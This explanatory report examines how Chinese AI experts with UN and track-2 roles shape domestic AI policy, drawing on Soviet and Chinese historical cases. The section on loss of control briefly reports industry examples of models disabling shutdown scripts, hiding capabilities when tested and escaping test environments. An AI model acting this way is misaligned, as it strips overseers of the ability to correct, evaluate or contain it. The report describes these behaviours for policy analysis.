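# How experts with international roles shape domestic AI policy in single-party states

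## Who are these experts, and how is policy made in a single-party state?

Zeng Yi is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, and has advised both the United Nations and the Chinese government on how to govern AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists him as a member of an expert panel that the Secretary-General announced in October 2023. The panel sat for twelve months, and its 39 members served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. Zeng's own list of his many posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, includes membership since 2019 of a national AI governance committee under China's science ministry.

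Other Chinese scientists, scholars and officials hold similar dual roles. They hear what foreign colleagues think about the dangers of advanced AI, and they talk to the people who write the rules in Beijing. It is hard to tell whether those conversations change policy, partly because the government discloses little about how it makes decisions, and partly because an expert and an official can arrive at the same idea separately.

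In a single-party state, one party holds power by law or in fact, and no other may compete for it. China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea are all single-party states. Most of the evidence comes from China, the only one with companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Four types of expert

Some of the experts are serving or retired officials. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Unlike Sun, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, no longer speaks for the government, so she can discuss an idea with foreigners without committing Beijing to it.

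A second type is the scholar who advises the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing chairs the national committee on which Zeng sits, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). He also founded a Tsinghua institute on the international governance of AI, where Fu Ying is honorary dean. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, served on the same UN panel as Zeng. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) names both Xue and Zhang as notable voices in the domestic debate.

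Senior scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng draw their authority from research. Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They can tell officials whether a risk is technically plausible, which diplomats and lawyers usually can't.

The remaining type of expert is the researcher at a think tank or private organisation. These organisations vary widely in how close they are to the state. Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, a research group on AI safety and governance with offices in Beijing and Singapore. A CNA report with the same title as the Reuters one quotes him on how Chinese and American experts frame AI risks. The industry ministry supervises another think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and Sheehan describes its staff as working closely with regulators.

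*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, because they bring technical knowledge and news of foreign practice and often advise high-level leaders. The paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

### What they discuss abroad, and where

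Much of the international conversation concerns loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese), the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and that people can no longer correct or stop it. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, gave examples from industry reports in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Some models had altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others hid their capabilities once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee also uses *shikong* for a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, so the scale of the danger is not clear from the word alone.

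Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study or test the risks of advanced AI. The United States and Britain founded theirs in late 2023, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2025, China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua and CAICT. The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

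Diplomats call talks between governments track 1 and talks between non-officials, such as scholars, track 2. The first track 1 meeting between the United States and China on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are track 2, Yao and other Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on lines that AI developers should not cross. Some people who write about these meetings also run them. Scott Singer, the first-named writer of the CnAISDA study, convenes track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile, *Scott Singer*. That gives him unusually good access to the participants and perhaps a reason to think the meetings matter.

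### From the Politburo to the ministries

Sheehan worked out how China makes AI policy by starting from finished regulations and tracing their terms and requirements backwards. Something in the world usually starts the process, such as the sudden popularity of ChatGPT. From there a policy passes, roughly, through these stages:

1. The Party's top leaders set a direction. They sit on the Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping. In 2018 Xi told the wider Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left it to others to decide what that required.
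2. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the direction into a national strategy. Its AI plan of 2017 set the goal of world leadership by 2030 but gave few concrete measures. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance*, call such plans "wish lists".
3. Ministries write the regulations, guidelines and action plans. They have a good deal of discretion over the content and often sign one another's documents, which helps with enforcement later.
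4. Provincial and local governments carry the policy out, adapt it and run pilot projects.

The State Council can issue administrative regulations on its own authority, but a law has to go through the National People's Congress, the legislature. The steps are less strictly ordered in practice, and Sheehan describes ideas moving back and forth between scholars, officials and party doctrine before anything becomes final.

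Four ministry-level bodies matter most for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and algorithms, and uses a registration system to decide which chatbots and other generative AI services may reach the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research and research ethics, and set up the expert committee that Xue chairs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, has gained influence over AI through its control over investment and computing infrastructure.

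The agencies disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Qiao-Franco and van Beek place the CAC on the side of stricter control and MIIT and MOST on the more lenient side. A public backlash against some use of AI tends to strengthen the CAC's side, while foreign competition and slow growth strengthen the other. The Party leaders above these agencies hold separate portfolios. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that supervises the CAC, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees technology and economic planning. A warning about AI sent up through the CAC therefore reaches a different leader from one sent up through the science system.

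### Why bargaining leaves room for outsiders

Ministries, regions and outside advisers bargain over policy within limits that the top leaders set, an arrangement political scientists call fragmented authoritarianism. The China scholar Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard traces the term to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Singer and colleagues call Fu Ying, Yao and Xue policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who invest time and reputation in getting a particular idea adopted in such a system.

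The bargaining helps such experts because ministries lack both knowledge of AI and a settled claim to regulate it. Sheehan notes that when CAC staff first met AI companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies resorted to metaphors. The CAC has often borrowed experts from think tanks attached to MIIT and MOST to help draft its rules. The Asia Society finds that no Chinese body yet combines expertise in evaluating frontier models with authority over them. An expert whose proposal fails at one ministry can take it to another, and because AI is a new field, fewer officials have old arrangements to defend.

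Divided authority also gets in the way. *Manoeuvring within a fragmented bureaucracy*, a study of healthcare reform in the city of Sanming, found that fragmentation both enabled and constrained local policy entrepreneurs. In AI, the foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including Xue's institute, so it is a natural patron for anyone with an international role. But the Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the bodies that manage AI at home. An expert whom the diplomats depend on may still have no influence over the CAC.

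Some scholars doubt that the model still fits China now that Xi has gathered so much power. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, a 2021 essay from the Japan Forum on International Relations, discusses this debate. When Xi cares about an issue, he can dictate the outcome, as he did with the Covid lockdowns. Sheehan saw no sign of this in AI regulation in 2023, and neither did Qiao-Franco and van Beek in 2025. The Asia Society argues that fragmentation has grown since the 2022 Party congress because Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios against each other instead of putting one of them in charge of AI.

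Xi addressed the subject more directly in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. Experts can cite such a statement, but it also limits what they can argue against. The bargaining model probably explains the details of Chinese AI rules better than their general direction, which outsiders can seldom contest in public.

### One word for safety and security

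Official documents that might show an expert's influence often use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for harm from the system itself and "security" for attackers and threats to the state. Chinese writers can leave the distinction open, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that Xi's use of the word includes national security.

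TC260's framework illustrates the difficulty, because its official English version translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The committee's list of *anquan* risks includes both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign governments that use export controls to cut off chips and software. The day after the framework's release, a foreign ministry spokesman promised in English to hold to "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Both are stock phrases whose Chinese versions contain *anquan*.

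Foreign readers can easily see agreement where there is little. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued this in July 2025, citing a Chinese standard for generative AI that foreigners might take for ordinary safety testing. The standard requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Colville was responding to people including Sheehan, who holds that the official concept of AI *anquan* has begun to include international concerns about catastrophe. There is evidence for both views. *Anquan* has kept its old meanings but has gained a new one since TC260 included loss of control in its first framework in 2024. What a document requires developers to do is therefore a better guide to its purpose than the word *anquan* in its title. For example, a bank of politically sensitive questions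 serves censorship, while a test of whether a model resists shutdown addresses loss of control.

The ambiguity may well suit the experts, who can use a heading the leadership has already approved to raise a concern they share with foreign scientists.

### What counts as influence

An expert can be a fixture at AI summits and change nothing at home. It helps to separate five results, from the weakest to the strongest:

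1. Access: decision makers hear the expert, through a committee seat, a lecture or a briefing. Xue's chairmanship is access. It does not show that anyone acted on his advice.
2. Adopted wording: an idea or phrase that the expert promoted turns up in an official text. "Preventing loss of control" became a principle of TC260's framework in 2025 and remains one, though the framework binds nobody.
3. A new institution: the government creates or backs a body to work on the problem. CnAISDA is the obvious case. Singer and colleagues call it a significant victory for the policy entrepreneurs, but they found few signs that it would take on domestic duties.
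4. A binding rule: developers who ignore the requirement face a penalty. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI qualify. Voluntary standards and company pledges do not.
5. Changed conduct: developers build, test or release their models differently. In October 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges from 2024, had fulfilled them.

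The results can come in a different order, since a laboratory can change how it tests models without waiting for a rule. The scale also can't be used to determine who deserves credit for a result. TC260's passage on loss of control could owe something to Chinese scientists with foreign contacts, to foreign research its drafters read themselves, or to regulators who were already worried. Before crediting an expert, one would want evidence that the expert argued for the idea first, had a way to reach the drafters, and left some trace in the text that the other explanations don't account for.

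## Have experts with foreign contacts changed policy in single-party states before?

Experts with foreign contacts changed policy most clearly in the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Scientists and policy analysts who met often with Western colleagues supplied much of the content of Mikhail Gorbachev's new security policy, and enough of them talked about it afterwards for outsiders to trace their influence. The influence of experts is harder to judge in China's decisions to end nuclear testing in 1996 and to pledge carbon neutrality in 2020, because the leaders had other good reasons to do what the experts wanted.

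### Scientists against missile defence

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how specialists influence governments in 1992, in a collection of papers on what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of specialists, often in several countries, who share values, standards of evidence, and beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Haas expected them to matter most when officials face a problem they don't understand and are not yet sure where their own interests lie. The specialists explain the danger and set out the options, and some take posts in government, where their view becomes routine. Haas thought an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, would give up its preferred policy if the evidence undermined the reasoning behind it.

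Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same collection. The community he described began with a group of strategists and scientists in the United States, who concluded in the late 1950s that the superpowers could make nuclear deterrence less dangerous by agreeing to limit their weapons. The Kennedy administration took up their argument, which then reached the Soviet Union through negotiations and meetings between scientists. The best known of these meetings were the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

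The argument about missile defence was the hardest part to accept because it is counterintuitive. If each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither has a reason to attack. But if one side builds a system that can shoot down most incoming missiles, the other has to worry that its rival will strike first and rely on that system to stop the weakened retaliation. The obvious response is to build more missiles. A defensive weapon can therefore speed up an arms race, and both sides may be safer if they agree to leave their cities undefended.

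In the mid-1960s, American scientists argued against missile defences to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere, and met considerable disagreement. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Yet in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defended areas.

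Adler argues that Soviet specialists absorbed the American reasoning and passed it on to their leaders. The order of events fits this explanation, but the leaders also had plainer reasons to sign. Their system around Moscow was expensive and of doubtful use against a large attack, and a treaty would hold back the more advanced system that the United States was about to deploy. The scientists' contacts help explain why both governments came to talk about defence as a source of danger. It is much less certain that Soviet leaders would have refused the treaty without those contacts.

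### How a West German idea reached Gorbachev

The evidence is better for the 1980s. Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* traces how the idea of common security spread from West Germany to the Kremlin. He first published the argument in 1994 as "Ideas do not float freely", under the name Thomas Risse-Kappen. Common security is the view that in the nuclear age neither side can make itself safe at the other's expense, because each is secure only when the other feels secure too. This view was alien to traditional Soviet military thinking, and it never became mainstream in Washington either.

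The idea of common security spread through a private commission, founded in September 1980 and named after Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister. Its members were mostly elder statesmen and women from around the world. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, introduced the idea to the commission. The Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, head of the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada, who admired Bahr and came to regard him as a friend. The commission's report, published in 1982 while Leonid Brezhnev was still in power, had almost no effect on Soviet policy. Gorbachev took office in 1985 and brought Arbatov into his inner circle of foreign policy advisers. In February 1986, Gorbachev told the Party Congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual.

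This is close to proof of influence. West Germans were using the idea by the late 1970s, Arbatov had access to the leader, and the speech resembles the Palme report. Gorbachev described his views on disarmament as "close or identical" to those of European Social Democrats. He may have said so to win them over, as Risse concedes. But he had shown few firm views on foreign policy before he took office, so he probably took this one from others. He also acted on it in December 1988, when he announced large troop cuts without asking for anything in return.

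Those cuts came partly from a second imported idea, nonoffensive defence, which means organising an army so that it can repel an invasion but not launch one. Andrei Kokoshin, Arbatov's deputy, learned of it from West European peace researchers in a Pugwash working group that began in 1984, then adapted it to Soviet conditions in articles he wrote with a general from the General Staff Academy. Senior officers tried to adopt the term without restructuring their forces, arguing that "defensive" described only the overall aim of Soviet doctrine. Gorbachev sided with the civilians. Two years after the troop cuts, even the defence ministry's draft doctrine defined a sufficient force as one that could not carry out large offensive operations.

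Soviet civilian experts had at first been hostile to nonoffensive defence, however, and their published views softened only after Gorbachev came to power. Risse takes this as a sign that people could now say what they thought, but they may also have noticed what the new leader wanted to hear. Experts' publications in any single-party state are hard to interpret for this reason, because an article that anticipates a policy looks much the same as one whose writer knew the policy was coming.

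### Velikhov and the test moratorium

Scientists took a more direct part in Soviet policy on nuclear testing. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and advised Gorbachev, supported the moratorium. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda and objected that nobody could verify a test ban.

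Velikhov responded by letting American scientists try monitoring from Soviet territory. In 1986 the Academy reached an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and that summer American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The partners also put stations near the American site in Nevada. Risse judges that the project publicly demonstrated that outsiders could verify a comprehensive test ban, which weakened a main American objection to such a ban.

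The instruments are better evidence of expert influence than the moratorium. A pause in testing required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union and embarrassed Reagan, and any competent propagandist could have proposed it. But the government had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, and it still invited foreigners to set up equipment beside a nuclear test site. Economic strain didn't require this, and the armed forces had strong reasons to object. It is hard to see how it could have happened without scientists who already trusted each other and knew what the equipment could and couldn't detect.

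### Was it the economy?

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Kenneth Oye, whose work Risse discusses, argues that long economic decline made a policy change necessary, while nuclear deterrence ruled out the military adventures that a declining power might otherwise try. Other writers credit Reagan's arms build-up, which they say left Gorbachev no choice.

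Risse accepts that the economy made some change likely, but he argues that it doesn't explain why Gorbachev chose this change. Gorbachev could have returned to the ordinary arms control of the 1970s, which would also have saved money. China's leaders faced roughly similar economic conditions and reformed their economy without loosening political control. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same economy and Reagan's military build-up, but they walked out of arms talks in 1983 and produced more missiles. Some Soviet reformers said Reagan had made their work harder.

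The political scientist Jack Snyder (1988), writing while the events were under way, offered a subtler rival explanation. He argued that Gorbachev's domestic programme required a larger Soviet role in the world economy and lower military spending, and that Gorbachev and his allies put forward security concepts that served it. They could do so because the military had lost much of its power in the ruling coalition.

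Economic pressure alone explains why Soviet leaders needed to cut the army, but not why they chose the policy they did. A politician who wants to cut the army will find somebody to tell him that a smaller one is safer. But he can choose only from the ideas available, and in 1985 those included a detailed doctrine that Arbatov and Kokoshin had brought back from meetings with Western Europeans. The experts seem to have determined much of what the new policy contained, but to have had little influence on whether there would be one.

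### Why a centralised state can move quickly

Risse argues that an idea from abroad needs a way into the political system and then allies inside who can win the argument. In a closed dictatorship like the Soviet Union, getting in was very hard, because the top leaders decided whom they would listen to and there were few other people worth persuading. Once a leader did listen, winning the argument was easy, because nobody had to persuade a parliament or the voters.

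In the United States, by contrast, the partners in the seismic project had no trouble reaching Congress. In the autumn of 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to testing, but a coalition of the Reagan administration, Republicans and some leading Democrats defeated it. According to Risse, the idea of common security took less than four years after the Palme report to affect policy in Moscow and about ten in West Germany, where the parties, churches and trade unions had to accept the idea first. The West German consensus had much wider support.

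Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, reaches a similar conclusion from Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. In the 1980s, under tight political control, supporters of disarmament with foreign contacts had considerable success on both issues. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, they could campaign much more freely but found it harder to get their policies carried out. The explanation for this paradox, as Evangelista calls it, is that their influence had come from a leader who could make the rest of the state obey.

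A centralised state can also drop an idea quickly. If only the leader had to accept it, the policy can end when he changes his mind or loses his job. Gorbachev began the nuclear test moratorium on his own authority and ended it in February 1987, when the Americans still hadn't joined. Soviet testing continued until October 1990.

The argument fits Gorbachev better than his predecessors. Risse says contacts with Western experts had a negligible effect under Brezhnev, but the ABM Treaty dates from Brezhnev's time. Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, traces the scientists' contacts back to the 1950s and treats missile defence as one of their successes. If he is right, experts can influence policy without a reforming leader. It may be enough that the leader has no settled view and the advice happens to suit other interests, though the experts would then deserve less credit.

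### China stops testing

Chinese arms control in the 1990s involved more bargaining than the Soviet case. For decades, China had denounced nuclear treaties it considered unfair or joined ones that required no concessions. But Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), describe the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature (Johnson, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, 2013).

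The decision divided the government. The armed forces and the nuclear weapons laboratories did not oppose a ban in principle, but said that China was "not technically ready". The United States had carried out far more tests and had better ways to maintain its warheads without them. If it also built missile defences, China might lose the ability to retaliate. The foreign ministry argued that China's reputation as a responsible power was at stake, and that a ban would help create the peaceful conditions its economy needed. Sha Zukang, who represented China at the talks in Geneva, was especially active in making this case to the military leadership.

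People with foreign contacts were on both sides of the internal debate over a test ban, so it was not simply a contest between worldly diplomats and isolated generals. Zou Yunhua, a military officer who served with the delegation in Geneva, called a test ban "an inevitable development" as early as 1994. Much of what foreigners know about the internal arguments comes from Xiangli Sun, a physicist at a weapons research institute who wrote a paper on them for Stanford University in 1997.

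Gill and Medeiros find that the leaders accepted the foreign ministry's argument and overruled the military. Their article also contains most of the evidence for other explanations. By 1996 China was under heavy diplomatic pressure. After France finished its last test series in January, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about the environmental effects of China's test site. Japan suspended its grant aid after a test in May 1995 and restored it in 1997, but never cut its far larger loans.

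The weapons laboratories got much of what they wanted before China stopped testing. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than double its usual rate. Its negotiators slowed the test-ban talks by insisting on an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. They dropped this and other demands shortly after Beijing announced in June that it would conduct only one more test. In 1999 the government claimed that China had mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturisation of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If that is true, the leaders may have known that they could safely stop testing.

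Chinese leaders said from the start of the negotiations in January 1994 that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that they had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier. If so, what Chinese diplomats learned from foreign colleagues in Geneva can't have produced that decision. It could have affected the later concessions, and it probably gave Sha better arguments for defending the decision against the military.

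The foreign ministry had less influence when money was involved. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. By one former official's account, the ministry tried to alter the deal to limit the diplomatic damage, but senior officials overruled it because they feared losing a lucrative sale. Around that time, an arms company official told the ministry to review how it could help raise funds. The diplomats had the same kind of foreign contacts in both cases, but in the missile sale their opponents stood to lose hard currency.

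### Did the Chinese learn or adapt?

In January 1996, before China had signed, Alastair Iain Johnston's article "Learning versus Adaptation" offered China scholars a way to tell whether treaties like this one reflected new beliefs. Johnston says a government learns when its officials change their beliefs about how the world works or about what they want from it, and adapts when they keep the same beliefs but change their tactics because circumstances have changed. A state may sign a test ban because it has come to think that arms races make everybody less safe, or because it has decided that open refusal would do it too much harm, even though it still wants the largest arsenal it can get.

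A country can sign a treaty whether it has learned or only adapted, so Johnston looked for other evidence. He first considered what China gave up. A country can join treaties that restrict only others without changing its beliefs, and that described most of China's record until the mid-1990s. He also looked at how Chinese strategists discussed nuclear weapons. If they had learned, they should have begun to recognize that China's own build-up could frighten others and make China less safe. Instead, many were arguing for a more capable force. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, also published in 1996, Johnston estimated that China could increase its arsenal by two to three times. He listed its arms control commitments as only one of four things that might stop it. He thought adaptation explained the change in policy better than learning did.

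The available evidence on the test ban decision supports him. The foreign ministry won by appealing to China's interests, and Gill and Medeiros found no sign in the public record that the leaders had adopted a more internationalist view of security. But this does not settle the matter, because an official who had come to believe in cooperation for other reasons would still be wise to talk about national interests in front of generals.

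Johnston later found the choice between learning and adaptation too narrow. His *Social States* examines Chinese diplomats in several security forums between 1980 and 2000 and distinguishes three ways contact with foreigners can change what a government does. Diplomats may copy a forum's habits because they are new to it (mimicking), cooperate because they want approval or dislike being shamed (social influence), or change their minds (persuasion). He concludes that China took on commitments that limited its own freedom partly because its officials spent more time in these forums.

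Social influence is a useful addition because it explains how a government can make a real sacrifice for the sake of its standing without having learned anything about nuclear weapons. It also fits the history of China's defence white papers. The first, in 1995, contained little that was new, but foreign governments received it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected. According to Gill and Medeiros, many diplomats then called for a fuller one, which appeared in 1998.

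The foreign ministry's gains outlasted the argument over testing. In 1997 it set up a department for arms control and disarmament while the rest of the ministry was shrinking. People whose careers depend on a policy are likely to defend it even if nobody's beliefs have changed. China still hasn't ratified the test ban treaty, and neither has the United States, according to The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*. Early in 2026 Washington accused China of conducting a test in 2020, which, if true, would be evidence against learning. But *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (Johnston 2021) challenges the view, common in Washington, that decades of engagement failed to change Chinese preferences about international rules.

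### Xie Zhenhua and the carbon pledge

On 22 September 2020 Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China would aim to become carbon neutral before 2060. The pledge surprised most foreign observers, and press reports soon linked it to Xie Zhenhua. Xie had been a deputy head of the NDRC, China's economic planning body, and had led the country's delegation at climate talks for much of the previous decade. By 2020 he was running a climate institute at Tsinghua University and advising the environment ministry. The government made him its special envoy for climate change only in February 2021, after the pledge.

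His institute had coordinated a large modelling project on how China could cut its emissions over the following decades. The researchers worked out how power stations, industry and transport would have to change to meet different temperature goals, and roughly what this would cost. They presented the results publicly in October 2020, a few weeks after Xi's speech. In November, Bloomberg News reported that the research had helped to shape the decision.

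Xie was an official who had moved to a university, so the epistemic community model fits him poorly. Robert Putnam's 1988 account of diplomacy as a two-level game fits better. It describes a negotiator who bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. The negotiator can use foreign expectations to win over opponents at home, and domestic resistance to justify asking for concessions abroad. Xie had spent years in that position. He also knew from the NDRC which objections the economic planners would raise, and his team at Tsinghua could answer them with numbers.

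Rival explanations for the pledge are strong. The United States was about to leave the Paris climate agreement, so a pledge was an easy way for China to look like the responsible power. European leaders had asked for a neutrality target at a summit with Xi eight days before the speech. Chinese companies already dominated the production of solar panels and batteries, and the country depended heavily on imported oil. Any of these could have led Xi to make a similar announcement without Tsinghua's help.

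Modelling could have affected the date and the leaders' confidence that they could meet it. A government is unlikely to set a target year before somebody has checked that the target is possible. The other evidence for the experts' influence is mainly the order of events and the accounts of people close to the project, who had reasons to credit it with a large role. No detail of the policy has come to light that the modellers wanted and nobody else had any reason to request, which would be the equivalent of the Semipalatinsk instruments.

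In October 2021 the central authorities published detailed plans for meeting the target, whereas Gorbachev's moratorium never received any. But the pledge set a date nearly forty years away, which left local governments free to focus on energy supply for the next winter. Power shortages that autumn led officials to order more coal production, and approvals for new coal-fired power stations rose sharply the following year.

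### Conditions to check against AI

The cases share enough conditions to suggest what to look for in the record on AI, but these conditions show only where influence was possible. Better evidence that experts did influence a policy would be a specific concession in it, such as allowing the instruments near Semipalatinsk.

1. The leaders wanted a change or were unsure what to do. Gorbachev needed a new foreign policy, and China in the early 1990s was trying to escape its isolation after the Tiananmen crackdown. For AI, look for a leader who raised the problem before officials had settled on an answer, and compare the date with that of the expert's proposal.
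2. The expert could reach the leadership personally or through a patron. Arbatov and Velikhov advised Gorbachev, and Sha had the foreign ministry behind him. A seat on a committee is weak evidence of this. A dated briefing, or a research project that a senior official commissioned, is stronger.
3. The idea helped some part of the government against a rival. Soviet civilians used nonoffensive defence against the general staff, and the test ban raised the foreign ministry's standing. One can check which AI agency gained staff, money or authority from a proposal, and whether that agency had sponsored the expert.
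4. The expert had a domestic argument as well as an international one. The foreign ministry's case for the test ban was about China's economy and reputation. Papers written in Chinese for officials should therefore give reasons that would persuade someone with no interest in cooperating with foreigners.
5. Powerful opponents could afford to lose. China's weapons scientists had completed their tests, the Soviet military had lost political ground, and the carbon deadline was decades away. Where the cost was immediate, as with the missile sale to Saudi Arabia, foreign contacts did the diplomats little good. A rule that would make Chinese AI companies delay a valuable model is thus a much harder test of influence than a statement of principle.

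## Which Chinese experts sit in international AI forums, and who puts them there?

The same few Chinese experts keep appearing in international talks on advanced AI, but no single authority picks them. The United Nations selects the members of its panels, foreign governments decide whom to invite to their summits, and the scientists who run private dialogues invite colleagues they already trust. The Chinese government appoints its official delegates and controls the guest lists of its own conferences. It probably also has some say over who attends the other forums, since almost all of these experts work for state universities or laboratories, whose staff usually need permission for official travel abroad.

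### Seven people with a foot in both worlds

| Expert | Roles at home | Roles abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of the science ministry's AI governance committee; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | UN advisory body, 2023–24; China's nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report; signatory of statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) |
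| Xue Lan | Chair of the same committee; dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance | IDAIS signatory |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI; member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Co-convener of IDAIS; senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; honorary dean of Xue's institute; founder of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | IDAIS signatory; speaker at the Munich Security Conference |
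| Zhang Linghan | Law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law; a leader of the group behind a 2024 scholars' draft of an AI law | UN advisory body, 2023–24 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua professor; member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering; former president of the technology company Baidu | Co-convener of IDAIS; senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Lab; chair of TC260's working group on AI safety | Frequent speaker alongside foreign scientists at the World AI Conference |

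Four of the seven are based at Tsinghua, so a foreign organiser who knows one of them can easily find the others. But this also means that foreigners hear a rather narrow range of Chinese opinion.

An expert's prominence abroad is a poor guide to his authority in China. Zhou has the fewest foreign posts of the seven, yet since March 2026 he has chaired the group that drafts China's national standards on AI safety. Yao is far better known abroad but holds no comparable post in regulation. Zhou's deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security testing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on recognising test results across borders.

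The seven also differ over how soon the worst dangers might arrive. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin estimated that truly autonomous artificial general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away, but he judged that the risk of AI being misused to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium.

### The United Nations picks its own members

The Secretary-General chose the members of the UN's first panel, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, after an open call for nominations in 2023. Its two Chinese members, Zeng and Zhang Linghan, were both directly connected to rule-making in China. In its final report the panel recommended a new scientific body, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025.

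Governments have more influence over this successor, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 applications, the Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence". The rules allow at most two members of any nationality, and China has two, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

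Song heads the AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He also runs a Shanghai centre, under the UN's industrial development agency, through which more than 30 countries cooperate on AI. In China, he has worked on national standards, especially for embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institution that the Zhejiang provincial government set up in 2017.

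Concordia AI observes that both men have backgrounds in industry, capacity-building and institutional governance. Capacity-building means helping countries, usually poorer ones, acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on this in 2024, so the men's backgrounds suit Beijing's diplomacy. They also suit the UN, because most member states worry more about being left behind by AI than about losing control of it. We can therefore infer little from their selection about whether Beijing lobbied for them. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, although it is hard to imagine either man applying without his employer's approval.

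An expert can most easily introduce ideas at home when he already has the standing to explain them. Song could take a proposal about testing robots, or about sharing AI with developing countries, to people who know him from standards work. Neither he nor Wang built his reputation on studying models that deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown. If the panel hears new evidence on those subjects, Chinese officials may be more likely to ask Zeng or Zhou to explain it.

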